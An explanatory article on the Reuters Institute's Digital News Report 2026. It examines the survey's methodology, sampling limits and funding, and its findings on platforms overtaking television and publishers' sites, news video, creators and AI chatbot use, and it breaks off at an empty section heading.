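# The Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026: platforms, publishers, AI and trust in news

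## What the report is and how its survey is made

The *Digital News Report 2026* is the Reuters Institute's fifteenth yearly survey of how people get news and what they think of it. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, began the series in 2012 and published this edition on 16 June 2026. Jim Egan was the lead author, with Amy Ross Arguedas, Craig Robertson, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, Nic Newman and Richard Fletcher. The main findings were that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news (54% of respondents, against 52% for television and 51% for publishers' own websites and apps), that trust in news had fallen to 37%, and that 10% of people used AI chatbots for news each week.

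The Institute opened in November 2006 and grew out of an older Oxford fellowship programme. Newman led the first 14 editions of the report. Egan, who ran BBC World News and bbc.com from 2012 to 2020, took over for 2026 and wrote the overview and a chapter on public service news. Ross Arguedas wrote on AI chatbots, Robertson on video, Newman on news creators, Fletcher on the decline of television, newspapers and radio, and Nielsen on impartiality. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations (2026) also lists Mitali Mukherjee, the Institute's director, as an author. Academic partners comment on their own countries, and many publish national reports from the same data. The 2026 survey reached 97,520 adults in 48 "markets", the Institute's word for the countries and territories it covers.

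### What the survey counts

Most of the figures on news use come from one question, in which respondents tick every source on a list that they have used for news in the last week. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2021 Questionnaire* (2021), the list has two entries for television, one for radio, two for print and four for websites and apps (those of newspapers, news magazines, television and radio companies, and other news outlets). Social media has one entry, with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as examples. People who tick more than one entry then name their main source. The charts in the press release show that the 2026 survey kept the wording of the question (Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026)). The answers now include AI chatbots, which the 2021 survey did not cover.

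A platform is a third-party service through which people encounter news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) uses the term for social media, video networks and, more recently, AI chatbots, though the 54% headline figure excludes chatbots. A publisher is an organisation that produces news, such as a newspaper or broadcaster, and its owned websites and apps are the ones it runs itself.

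These categories cover how people get news, regardless of who made it. Someone who watches a BBC report on YouTube has used a platform for news, and may or may not also tick the entry for broadcasters' websites. The Reuters Institute points out that the news people get on social media and video networks often comes from established providers. So when platforms pull ahead of publishers' websites, publishers have lost some control over where people see their work, but not necessarily the audience for it.

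The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. The 2021 questionnaire lists MSN and Yahoo as examples of news websites, although both carry a lot of journalism from other publishers. Search engines and news aggregators are missing from the main question and appear in a separate one about how people came across stories online, so someone who searches for a story on Google and reads it on a newspaper's site can correctly tick the newspaper's site. The examples have also changed. The Reuters Institute's *Survey Questions* (2015) included Google News among the news websites, and its social media entry mentioned Facebook and Twitter but not YouTube. Comparisons going back a decade therefore span some changes in what the question prompted people to think of.

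In the survey, "AI chatbot" means a standalone service such as ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google Gemini. The term excludes Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written answers above ordinary search results) and answers from the AI Mode in Google's search. The Institute wants to measure intentional use, such as opening ChatGPT to ask about the news. Someone who types the same question into Google may see an AI answer without having sought one. The Institute adds that Google does not enable AI answers for most news searches.

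Google switches AI Overviews off for some news queries, especially those about breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of links to original reporting instead. Queries about the background to a story can still produce an AI answer, as the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) illustrates with searches about the Iran war. By March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews in every surveyed market except France. The 10% figure measures only deliberate chatbot use, so the share of people who see AI-written text about the news in any form is probably higher.

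### From panel to weighted sample

YouGov, a market research company, runs the survey online. It draws respondents from panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Some panels belong to partner firms and others to YouGov, which has over 30 million panel members worldwide.

David Eastbury of YouGov described the survey procedure in the methodology for the 2018 edition (Reuters Institute, 2018). YouGov recruits panel members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and records their age, gender, region and other details when they join. For each survey, it invites a group whose make-up matches the population on those traits. Only invited members can open the questionnaire, and each can answer it once. This keeps out people who might want to answer a poll in large numbers to sway it, but everyone on the panel still chose to join.

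According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology* (2026), fieldwork ran from mid-January to the end of February 2026. Surveys in individual markets ran for shorter periods. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026) dates the German survey to January, and the Australian survey ran from 9 January to 6 February, starting slightly before the Reuters Institute's stated period. Timing can affect answers. For example, the Reuters Institute thinks the Greenland crisis, which escalated during fieldwork, probably contributed to a rise in news avoidance in Denmark and Norway.

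YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each market, using quotas, which are targets for how many people of a given kind the sample should contain. It set quotas for age, gender and region in every market, and for education in every market except Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Peru and Thailand. In 13 markets, including the United States, Australia and much of Western Europe, it also set quotas for how people voted in the last national election.

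The sample rarely matches the quotas exactly, so YouGov then weights the answers. In Eastbury's example, a sample has 500 men and 500 women, but men make up 48% of the electorate. YouGov counts each man as 0.96 of a person and each woman as 1.04, so the men's answers count as 480 and the women's as 520. In practice, a computer adjusts for several traits at once, using targets from censuses, large official surveys and election results.

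In Australia, YouGov obtained 2,025 respondents from a panel of 652,655 adults, about one panel member in 320, according to the University of Canberra's national report, *Digital News Report 2026* (2026). YouGov used interlocking age and gender quotas, so it set targets for combinations such as women in a given age band, as well as for each gender and age band separately. It also set quotas for education, region, income and the result of the 2025 federal election. The sample included 105 people who do not use news.

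From 2012 to 2020 the Institute screened out people who, like those 105, had consumed no news in the past month. Since 2021 it has kept them in. They averaged 2–3% of the starting sample in each market, though in 2018 the share was below 1% in Finland and as high as 8% in the United States. The Institute estimates that the change moved some British, American and Australian figures by a point or two, and says it takes this into account when it interprets trends across those years.

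### Who is missing, and what people remember

The samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English-speakers rather than the whole population, because the Institute found no way to reach other groups representatively online. Nobody over 50 took part in Kenya or Nigeria. Respondents could choose Hindi in India and Swahili in Kenya, but the vast majority chose English. The report's figures for India therefore describe only young, fairly well-educated people with internet access.

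Every market has a milder form of the same problem, because an online survey misses people who are not online, and they tend to be older and poorer and to rely more on television, radio and print. The Reuters Institute says its samples tend to overstate online news use and understate offline use, and advises readers to treat the results as representative of the online population. It expects the difference to be small in Northern and Western Europe, where typically more than 95% of people have internet access, but large in South Africa (78%) and India (70%), and it urges caution in comparing such markets with others.

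Weighting does not remove this bias, because it can only correct for traits that YouGov has measured and has targets for. A 70-year-old who joined an online panel may well spend more time on a phone than most 70-year-olds. If the sample has too few older people, YouGov gives that person's answers more weight, which corrects the sample's age profile but not the difference in habits.

YouGov has taken a more optimistic view. In the 2018 methodology, Eastbury argued that internet access was so widespread that the views of people online and offline had become mostly indistinguishable. He added that every method has biases, because response rates to telephone polls had typically fallen below 10% and people give safer answers when an interviewer is listening. He cited a 2010 experiment in which Chang and Krosnick randomly assigned people to answer on a computer or to an interviewer. Those at the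 computer were less likely to give the same rating to item after item and were less influenced by the order of the options. That is decent evidence that people answer more carefully on a screen, but it has no bearing on who is in the sample. Even if people online and offline hold very similar opinions, they obviously differ in their use of online news.

The survey also relies on people's memory of what they did last week. The Reuters Institute warns that their answers will not always match what they did, or industry data from web-tracking. The German country page, by Hölig, Behre and Möller, includes a note that the audience figures for individual news brands are based on respondents' recall. Memory is likely to be weakest for news that people weren't looking for. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most users say they generally see news only when they are there for other reasons, and they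 may not remember a headline they scrolled past several days earlier. Such forgetting would make the survey understate the use of platforms for news, while the online sample tends to make it overstate that use. Nobody can tell from the survey alone how far the two errors offset each other.

### The March repolls

The 2026 data on individual social media and video networks, such as Facebook, X and Instagram, were collected separately from the rest. After the main fieldwork, the Institute discovered a fault in how the questionnaire presented these networks. In the second half of March, it repeated the questions about using them for any purpose and for news in all 48 markets. The new samples followed the same quotas but had 1,000 people per market, half the usual number.

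The 54% figure comes from the general question about sources, which the Institute did not need to repeat. The figures for each named network come from the repoll and are harder to compare with earlier years. The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* (2025) describes the same design as in 2026 and mentions no repolls, so comparing Facebook use between the two editions means comparing about 2,000 people per market in January and February 2025 with 1,000 in March 2026. The news had also changed by the time of the repoll. Before the Iran war began, the Institute asked people in the main survey to judge coverage of the big international stories. By the last week of March, it was asking Americans how they followed that war. A major conflict may send people to particular networks for a few weeks.

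There were two smaller repolls, each in a single country. In Colombia, the Institute repeated its questions about the reach of news brands and trust in them after two well-known radio stations, Caracol Radio and W Radio, merged during fieldwork. In the United States, it repeated some questions about paying for online news. The share who pay was 13% in the original sample and 16% in the repoll. The report uses 16%, although the Institute warns that 13% may appear elsewhere. The same company ran both polls, a month or two apart and with the same quotas, so the difference gives a fair idea of how much a single national figure can move for reasons other than a change in habits.

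### What "global" means

The Institute's global figures are averages across the 48 markets. Since the samples are all about the same size, each market contributes about one forty-eighth of the result whatever its population, so India counts as much as Norway. If the figures were weighted by population, India alone would make up about a third of the average, and that third would rest on a sample of younger English-speakers. Equal weighting is easier to defend, but it means that "54% of people globally" describes the typical surveyed market, not the world's population.

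The choice of markets shapes the average. Counting Turkey, 25 of the 48 markets are in Europe, so Europe accounts for slightly more than half of every global figure. Africa has four markets, and mainland China is absent. The four markets with younger, English-speaking samples make up a twelfth of the average. If those samples overstated some online habit by 30 percentage points (pp) relative to the national populations, they would raise the global figure by 2.5pp, which is more than the gap between social media and television in the headline result. The Oxford report includes all 48 markets in its global figures, while the *Digital News Report 2026* from Canberra leaves some countries out of its global comparisons because their sampling differs.

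The set of markets has also grown, from 46 in 2021–2023 to 47 in 2024 and 48 since 2025. This has a modest effect on recent trends. If both new markets stood 20pp above the average of the other 46, they would raise the overall average by about 0.8pp. When the Institute compares interest in news with 2021, it uses only the 46 markets for which it has figures in both years.

The record since 2021 is much more reliable than claims that go back further, which need more care. The Reuters Institute describes the 2026 level of trust as the lowest since it began measuring trust in 2015, but the 2015 report covered only 12 countries, most of them rich and European. Part of any difference between the 2015 and 2026 global averages may therefore come from the countries added in between. In 2018, the Institute itself wrote that its all-country figures were meant only to show overall tendencies.

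### Chance, bias and the 2pp rule

Opinion polls usually come with a margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,000 people and an answer of 50%, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would fall within that distance of the true figure. Averaging 48 independent samples of that size divides the margin by √48, or roughly 6.9, to give about 0.3 percentage points, because chance errors in different markets partly cancel.

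The same formula gives margins for changes between years and for the smaller March samples:

| Margin for an answer near 50%, if the samples were random | One market | Average of 48 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Figure from the main survey (2,000 people per market) | 2.2pp | 0.3pp |
| Change between two main surveys | 3.1pp | 0.4pp |
| Figure from the March repoll (1,000 people per market) | 3.1pp | 0.4pp |
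| Change from the 2025 survey to the March repoll | 3.8pp | 0.5pp |

The Institute rightly publishes no margins of error based on sample size, because the formula for them assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection. YouGov's respondents volunteered for a panel, so nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in the sample, except that people who never go online had none. Statisticians call this a non-probability sample. A margin calculated from its size would account for random variation in who was drawn from the panel, but not for differences between panel members and other people.

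Instead of a margin of error, the Institute gives a rule of thumb that differences of 2pp or less are very unlikely to be statistically significant, and it generally does not mention them. Its press release applies this rule to individual countries, which is consistent with the arithmetic, since 2pp is close to the random margin of error for one market. The rule is somewhat lenient for changes over time, because the measured share for a source that half the population uses could rise or fall by 3pp in one country by chance alone. It fits smaller shares better, since the margin of error on a year-to-year change in one market is about 1.9pp for something that about one person in ten does.

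The rule is far too strict as a test of chance for the global averages, because a 1pp change across 48 markets is already more than twice the random margin for a change. The Reuters Institute still applies it to them, and cautions against putting much weight on the 2pp gap between social media and television. That caution is sound because bias could account for the whole gap, although chance would account for only about half a point of it with 97,520 respondents.

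Leaving out people who are offline could change which news source ranks first. Suppose that 54% of people online use social media for news and 52% watch television news. Suppose also that 5% of adults in the average market are offline, and that 80% of them watch television news and none uses social media. Among all adults, social media then falls to about 51% and television rises to about 53%. With the other assumptions unchanged, an offline share of 2.4% would be enough to produce a tie. These assumptions are only illustrative, and memory errors could push the other way, but a larger sample from the same online panel would not settle which source is ahead in the whole population, because it would still leave out people who are offline.

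The survey's trends are more reliable than its figures for any single year. If the panel overstates social media use by the same amount every year, the error drops out when one year's figure is subtracted from the next. That holds only while the method stays the same, and the decision to keep non-news users from 2021, the growing list of markets and the March repoll all changed it. But YouGov ran the main survey in 2025 and 2026 with nearly the same design in the same number of markets, so a 3pp shift in a global average between those two years is hard to attribute to chance, and a bias would have had to change quickly to cause it.

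### Who pays for the report

The Institute's core funding comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The report has separate sponsors, and the largest is Google, through its Google News Initiative. Google has supported the report since 2015, and YouTube, which Google owns, became a sponsor in 2023. The agreement that funded the 2026 edition and a related research programme, the Digital News Project, was worth $2.07 million, including YouTube's share (Reuters Institute, *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*). A further extension to August 2027 is worth $2.16 million (Reuters Institute, *Google, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*, 2026).

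The other sponsors include BBC News, the Japanese broadcaster NHK, the Reuters news agency, the British, Irish and Dutch media regulators, the public relations firm Edelman UK, the Korea Press Foundation, Norway's Fritt Ord Foundation, and universities and research institutes in Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada and Denmark.

Google has an obvious interest in the survey, which measures people's use of YouTube, search engines and chatbots such as Gemini, and their trust in what they find there. Broadcasters and news agencies have their own interests, often opposed to Google's. The Institute calls the report an "independent academic study" in both funding announcements, but doesn't explain there how it protects that independence, for instance whether sponsors can propose questions or see drafts. The overview does include findings unfavourable to Google, such as low public trust in chatbot answers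 and a steep fall in traffic from Google search to publishers. The Institute also releases the full questionnaire and raw data tables under a licence that encourages reuse, so outsiders can examine the wording of the questions and reanalyse the figures.

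## Survey evidence on where people get news

The headline result comes from asking which sources, if any, people have "used in the last week as a source of news". Respondents can choose several, so one source can gain without another losing. The table shows the average across markets for the three leading groups of sources. The 2021 figures come from Press Gazette (2026), a British trade publication for journalists, which also reported the latest changes for television and websites. Each 2025 figure is the 2026 figure minus the change over the past year, and may be off by a point because of rounding.

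| Used for news in the last week | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Television | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| Publishers' own websites and apps | 63% | 53% | 51% |

Social media and video networks took the lead in 2026, even though their share was smaller than in 2021. Television was 8 percentage points ahead of them in 2021 and is now 2 points behind, because its share fell by 12 points. Publishers' websites and apps also lost 12 points. The Reuters Institute would rather call this a drift than a shift. It adds that the news industry is well aware of television's decline but pays less attention to the similar decline of its own websites.

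Using 2021, a pandemic year, as the starting point makes little difference. Since the 2020 survey, which came before the pandemic had taken hold in most countries, television has fallen by 13pp and websites and apps by 12pp.

The past year looks different from the five-year trend, because platforms rose by 3pp while the other two sources each fell by 2pp. Without that rise, platforms would have stayed at 51%, level with websites and a point behind television. They would probably still have moved ahead later, since television would drop below 51% in 2027 if it kept losing 2pp a year.

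### Facebook and the rise in 2026

Use of social media and video networks for news rose unevenly, increasing in 22 of the 48 markets. If the other 26 showed no net change, the 22 must have gained an average of about 6.5 percentage points.

The Reuters Institute suspects that some of the growth came from people being shown more news. Meta, which owns Facebook, said in 2025 that it would increase the amount of news on the platform. Someone who uses Facebook as before but sees more news there may now tick social media as a news source.

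The figures for Facebook fit that explanation. Facebook's use for news fell slowly for years before recovering to 43% in 2026. The growth was strongest among people aged 45 and over, with no statistically significant growth among those aged 18–24. But Facebook's recovery is only loosely linked to the 3pp rise, because extra news on Facebook raises the general figure only if it reaches people who would otherwise not have ticked social media at all. People who already watched news on YouTube, for example, would have been counted anyway.

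American data suggest that Facebook's growth as a news source is real but began too early for Meta's 2025 announcement to explain all of it. In the Pew Research Center's annual surveys, the share of Americans who regularly get news on Facebook rose from 30% in 2023 to 33% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 40% in 2026 (Atske, 2026, *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*). Among Facebook users, it rose from 43% in 2023 to 57% in 2026. The first increase in the overall share came in 2024, a presidential election year, before Meta's announcement. The largest came in 2025 and is at least consistent with an effect from Meta's change.

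### Whether platforms have "overtaken" television and websites

The Institute's press release announced that platforms had overtaken publishers. The evidence for that is weaker for television than for websites.

Platforms lead television by 2 percentage points, a gap the Institute advises interpreting with caution in a footnote to its overview. As the calculation in the previous section showed, including a small number of offline television viewers could reverse the order. Platforms and television appear to be about level among people who are online, with television losing ground.

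Platforms lead publishers' websites and apps by 3 percentage points. Including offline people would shrink this lead slightly but could not reverse it, because they use neither. If 5% of adults are offline, the shares among all adults are about 51% for platforms and 48% for websites and apps. Memory errors probably do not reverse the lead either. People are more likely to forget news they came across by accident on a social network than a visit to a news site, so the true lead could well be larger.

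In the report's abstract, the Reuters Institute (2026) writes that platforms have "displaced" websites and television as the most widely used way of getting news. That ranking is correct, with the caveat about television, but most people have not replaced those sources with platforms. Only 12% of respondents, up from 6% in 2020, get news solely from social media and video networks. They make up roughly 22% of those who use these networks for news. The Institute thinks that many people in this group are in effect withdrawing from news, and see it only occasionally while doing other things online.

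The ranking also reflects how news reaches people more than who produced it. The Reuters Institute acknowledges in its video chapter that it cannot estimate how much of the audience for news videos on platforms goes to videos from newspapers and broadcasters.

Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) partly fills that gap for Britain. Ofcom, the British media regulator and a sponsor of the *Digital News Report*, found that BBC News was the provider people most often reported seeing across the major social media and video services. BBC News reaches 77% of adults directly, and 80% when those services are included. Among people aged 16–24, the figure rises from 66% to 73%. So most people who see BBC News on a platform already get it directly from the BBC, and platforms extend its reach modestly, though more among young people.

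Britain is unusual. The Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026) describes the country's news use as still dominated by print and broadcast brands. Few countries have a broadcaster with the BBC's reach. Even in Britain, the mix of news producers varies by platform. Ofcom found that children aged 12–15 who get news on TikTok were slightly more likely to see it from influencers and other independent creators (46%) than from British broadcasters (42%). On YouTube, 64% of users that age saw news from broadcasters.

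### Main sources of news

Between 2021 and 2026, the share of people who named social media and video networks as their main source of news rose from 22% to 30%, although slightly fewer people used these platforms for news at all. Among people who got news on the platforms, about 39% called them their main source in 2021 (22 out of 56), and about 56% did in 2026 (30 out of 54). The main-source share is therefore better evidence of change than overall use, because it reflects how much more this audience now relies on the platforms.

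Platforms can become people's main source of news without people coming to prefer them. Someone who used to watch the evening news and check Instagram, and then stopped watching, now has Instagram as a main source without using it any more than before. The Reuters Institute expects that some people find platforms a better way to get news, while others have just dropped television and news websites. The survey does not separate the two groups, but the large falls in television and website use suggest that the second is substantial.

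The share of people whose main source of news is a platform rose in 22 markets between 2025 and 2026. It rose by 4 percentage points to 18% in Germany, where few people have relied on platforms for news, and by 8 points to 48% in Indonesia, where platforms have long been the leading source.

The share of people who get news from social media or video networks is 54%, or 56% if AI chatbots are included. Since 10% of people use chatbots for news, about eight in ten of those users must also get news from social media or video networks.

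### Differences between countries

Platforms are ahead of publishers' websites and apps in 30 of the 48 markets surveyed. Websites and apps still lead in Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The only other markets where they lead are in Europe, where they are ahead in at most 14 of the 25 markets surveyed.

Use of social media for news varies widely between countries. In a typical week, 40% of people in the UK use it for news, compared with 69% in Peru, so an average of 54% describes neither country well.

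### Age, and whether young people will change

Among people aged 18–24, 52% name social media, video networks or AI chatbots as their main source of news, 32 percentage points more than the next most popular answer. Television is still the main source for people aged 45 and over. News websites and apps no longer come first in any age group, and among people aged 18–34, their use has fallen faster than television news viewing. Publishers built these sites partly to reach readers print was losing, but the sites' audience is now starting to skew older.

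The same pattern appeared when the Institute asked Americans in late March how best to follow the war in Iran. People under 35 were more than twice as likely as older people to choose social media and video networks, and half as likely to choose television. In the older group, 19% relied mainly on news websites and apps. In the younger group, the share who relied mainly on news websites and apps was the same as the share who were not following the war at all.

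A difference between age groups in one year's survey has two possible explanations. People may change their habits as they get older, in which case today's 20-year-olds will start watching television later in life. Or each generation may keep the habits it formed when young, in which case television's audience will shrink as older viewers die. The Reuters Institute leans towards the second explanation and offers two pieces of evidence.

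Few people of any age have fixed news routines, and young people are the least likely to have them. Most respondents said that when, where and how often they get news varies from day to day. This is weak evidence that people will move away from older sources, since those without fixed routines could as easily move towards them.

The Reuters Institute asked people who had not used a news source in the past week whether they had ever used it weekly. Among 18–24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one weekly. The equivalent figure for television news was 21%. A caption in the report's overview mistakenly gives 56% as the share of all young people, but the figure excludes those who had read a newspaper that week.

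Egan told the German broadcaster DW that young people are "not only leaving" the news, and that most are "not even starting". The survey supports that for newspapers. But most young people who don't watch television news now did watch it every week at some point, perhaps because their parents had it on. Because they once had the habit, there is more room for them to return to it than to take up newspapers they never read.

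Age comparisons provide some further support for the Institute's view. It finds that people up to the age of 35 relate to news sources differently from older people. The oldest of this group were about 25 in 2016, so their habits still differ from those of older people after ten years of adult life. A firmer answer would require tracking one birth cohort through successive surveys.

### Which networks people use for news

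Facebook is the most widely used network for news, followed by YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. The table shows each network's use for news and its use for any purpose. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which estimates the share of each network's users who get news there.

| Average across 48 markets, 2026 | For news | For any purpose | Share of users who get news there |
|---|---|---|---|
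| Facebook | 43% | 67% | 64% |
| YouTube | 34% | 69% | 49% |
| Instagram | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| TikTok | 20% | 37% | 54% |

YouTube and Facebook have almost the same number of users, but Facebook leads as a news source because more of its users come across news there. Pew's US figures show a similar pattern. The share of users who regularly get news on each platform is 57% for Facebook, 53% for TikTok, 46% for Instagram and 41% for YouTube.

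X and YouTube are the only networks that more than half of users consider a useful way of getting news. Facebook's larger news audience therefore consists mostly of people who come across news while there for something else, so its size depends more on what Meta decides to show them.

The ranking varies by age and country. Instagram is the biggest network for news among people aged 18–24, at 42%, while X fell to 15% in that age group. More than half of respondents in Thailand and Kenya use TikTok for news, though the Kenyan figure is for younger English-speakers. The share is more than 40% in Peru, Malaysia and Indonesia, but only 10% in the United States and 7% in the UK.

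The report also charts news use by network since 2014, but those figures are not comparable with the ones above because they cover only the 12 markets with data for the whole period. The percentages are lower because the chart omits most of the countries where people use these networks heavily for news. It shows steady growth for WhatsApp, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, a decline for Facebook until this year's recovery, and little change for X, Snapchat and Facebook Messenger.

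Single-year changes for one network in one country need more careful interpretation. The Institute found that use of X for news in the United States fell by 7 percentage points in 2026, to about the same level as in the years before 2025. It attributes the high 2025 figure to events early that year, when Donald Trump returned to office and X's owner, Elon Musk, was running a government department. Pew's series shows no such jump, with 12% of Americans regularly getting news on X in 2024, 12% in 2025 and 10% in 2026.

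### Newer surveys from the UK and the United States

Ofcom and Pew both published new surveys in the autumn of 2026, and each reaches people whom the Reuters Institute misses. Ofcom conducts about 30% of its adult interviews face to face. Pew recruits its panel mainly by selecting home addresses at random, and its results cover all American adults, including those who do not use the internet. The American figures below come from Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). The British television figure comes from Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), which drew on the same survey as Ofcom's news report.

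| | Reuters Institute, 48 markets | Ofcom, UK | Pew, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 54% | 60% | 59% |
| Television | 52% | 76% | 63% |
| Publishers' websites and apps | 51% | 57% | 66% |
| What counts as use | In the last week | In the last month | Often or sometimes |
| Respondents | 97,520 | 5,397 | 5,166 |

Television is ahead of social media in both national surveys, by 16 percentage points in the UK and 4 in the United States. A global average is therefore a poor guide to two of the countries where people will quote it most, though these results don't contradict it.

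The surveys disagree about websites. The Reuters Institute does not list the United States among the markets where websites lead, yet Pew puts them 7pp ahead of social media. Pew's looser measure of use probably explains much of the difference. Someone who opens a newspaper's app twice a month may well answer "sometimes" to Pew, but usually won't have used it in the week the Reuters Institute asks about. Pew's gap almost disappears among people who say they often get news from a source, with 27% for websites and 26% for social media. Search is the most common digital source in Pew's survey, at 70%, but the Reuters Institute's main question leaves it out.

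Pew's trends also differ from the global ones. Between 2020 and 2026, the share of Americans who get news from television at least sometimes fell from 68% to 63%, and the share for news websites and apps fell from 68% to 66%. The corresponding declines in the Reuters Institute's averages were 13 and 12 percentage points. Social media rose from 53% to 59%, with all of the increase in the past year. Pew's measure may understate television's decline, since a person who cuts back from every day to once a week can still answer "sometimes". The share who often get news from television fell from 40% to 31%. In a single year, the share of Americans who prefer television for news dropped from 34% to 28%, while the share who prefer social media rose from 14% to 19%.

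Ofcom's figures are higher partly because Ofcom counts more things as news. It asks people what they have "seen or heard news on" in the past month, and reminds them to include news they just happened to see and news about sport, entertainment and celebrities. By this measure, 60% of British adults use social media and video services for news, compared with the Reuters Institute's 40% for social media in a typical week.

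Ofcom's results show how much a question's wording matters. In 2025, using an older version of the question, Ofcom found that 68% of people got news from television, including on-demand services. In 2026 the figure was 79%, even though the share of people in Britain who watch broadcasters' programmes in a given week had fallen from 73% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. Ofcom therefore warns against comparing the two years' news figures directly. The change in method moved the television figure by about 11pp, nearly as much as television lost in the Reuters Institute's survey over five years. This is a good reason to trust comparisons within one survey more than comparisons between surveys.

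The length of the period a survey asks about affects how many people seem to depend on one kind of source. Ofcom found that 2% of British adults get news from social media alone, compared with the Reuters Institute's global figure of 12% for social media and video networks. The strength of British broadcasters explains some of the difference. But almost everyone watches a television bulletin or opens a news site at least once a month, so asking about a month will give a lower figure for reliance on platforms alone than asking about a week.

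All these percentages count people, so someone who glimpsed a headline counts the same as someone who watched an hour of news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) also reports Ofcom's estimates of time spent. British adults spend an average of 72 minutes a day on news. About 26 of those minutes go to what Ofcom calls online intermediaries, which include search engines, news aggregators, social media, video services and AI tools, though some of that time must be spent on publishers' work. Publishers' own websites get 8 minutes, and the remaining 38 go to everything else, including television, radio and print. Intermediaries lead publishers' sites in Britain by 73% to 57% in number of users, but by more than three to one in time.

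## Survey evidence on video, news creators and paying for news

Most of the growth in platform use since the pandemic has come from video-based services, especially Instagram and TikTok. This matters for publishers' income as well as their reach, because publishers can make the most money from people who visit their own sites.

### News video

In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents watched news video online each week. For the first time, a majority did so in all 48 markets. More people watched news online than on broadcast television in all but Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands.

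The majority is very slim in some countries. The Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026) puts weekly viewing at around 50% in Germany, the UK and the Netherlands, so sampling error could put any of them below half. The upward trend is clearer, with viewing up from 40% in 2021 in the UK and from 45% in 2023 in Germany. Viewing exceeds 80% in Thailand, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa, which the Institute attributes partly to young populations, cheap mobile data and videos that play automatically.

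The growth in online news video is happening on platforms, where the share of people who watch it rose from 52% in 2020 to 65% in 2025, according to figures that Press Gazette (2025) reported from the previous edition. The share who watch it on publishers' own websites and apps fell by 10 percentage points between 2021 and 2026, to 23%, so publishers lost almost a third of their on-site video audience. If these two routes cover all online viewing, 54% of people watch news video on platforms but not on publishers' sites (77 minus 23).

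The report is less clear about when publishers lost those viewers. The overview says on-site viewing fell by 5pp in the last year, but the video chapter gives the same 5pp as the change since 2023. Both can be true only if viewing barely changed between 2023 and 2025 and then dropped in the last year. Otherwise, one of them has the wrong starting year. Since 2023, news video viewing has grown by 7pp on TikTok, 5pp on Instagram, 3pp on Facebook and 2pp on YouTube.

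Online video leads television in 45 markets by number of viewers, but the Reuters Institute accepts that people may well still spend more time watching television news. Most news videos on TikTok last less than two minutes, so someone would need to watch at least 15 of them to match a half-hour bulletin. The lead is therefore good evidence that watching news video online is widespread, but poor evidence about where people get most of their news.

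Online video and television also overlap. Half of respondents use a smart TV to watch news, either broadcast or on demand. Across 27 markets, 27% watch on-demand news on a television through apps such as YouTube. Among people who get news on YouTube, 21% watch live news there. Someone who switches from watching a bulletin on a broadcast channel to streaming it on the same television becomes an online viewer, even though little else about their viewing has changed.

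Publishers make some of the news video that people watch on platforms, though the survey cannot measure their share. The Institute thinks some publishers' audiences there have grown significantly. For those publishers, the drop to 23% may mean that viewers still watch their videos, but on platforms where each view earns less.

Other viewers watch people who are not backed by an established publisher. Politicians can now reach a large audience on video without a broadcaster. In 2025, for example, the former Polish president Andrzej Duda launched a show on Kanał Zero, a YouTube news channel with 2.2 million subscribers.

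### News creators

*How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (Reuters Institute, 2026) defines news creators roughly as individuals or small groups who publish mainly through social media and video networks and have some influence on public debate. In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents had got news in the past week from creators who focus on news, such as HugoDécrypte in France or Philip DeFranco in the United States. The figure rises to 46% when it includes creators who mostly do something else but sometimes discuss current affairs, such as Penguinz0, a YouTuber who became known for gaming.

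Of the 27% of respondents who used news-focused creators, 47% said these creators met most or all of their news needs, which is about 13% of all respondents. Only 3% of all respondents said creators met all their needs, which leaves about 10% who said most. The remaining 87% either don't use these creators or rely mainly on other sources.

The overview describes the 3% in a headline figure as people who "only get news from creators", but the question was about whether creators meet people's news needs, not which sources they use. The main text acknowledges that people in this group may still use other sources. Someone who wants very little news may get enough from one YouTuber and still watch the evening bulletin. Someone else might get news only from ten creators and say that some of their needs remain unmet. The true share who get news only from creators could therefore be above or below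 3%.

Reliance on creators varies widely by country. The share of people who say creators meet most or all of their news needs is 2% in the Netherlands, 15% in the United States and Hungary, 19% in Mexico, 23% in Peru and 26% in Thailand. It reaches 33% in Kenya and 34% in Nigeria, where the samples consist of younger English speakers. Reliance tends to be higher in countries where more people use social media as their main source of news.

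News creators also differ between countries. In the United States, many of the best-known are former television anchors, such as Tucker Carlson and Don Lemon. In Turkey, where Reporters Without Borders estimates that the government controls about 90% of national media, many are journalists who can no longer work freely in the mainstream press. Turkish viewers who switch from a television channel to one of these creators may be replacing government-controlled news with independent reporting. In Germany and the Nordic countries, the people respondents name as creators often still work for broadcasters or newspapers. One example is Jan Böhmermann, who presents a weekly satirical show with the public broadcaster ZDF, so established media lose little when people watch him on social media.

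### Whether creators replace publishers

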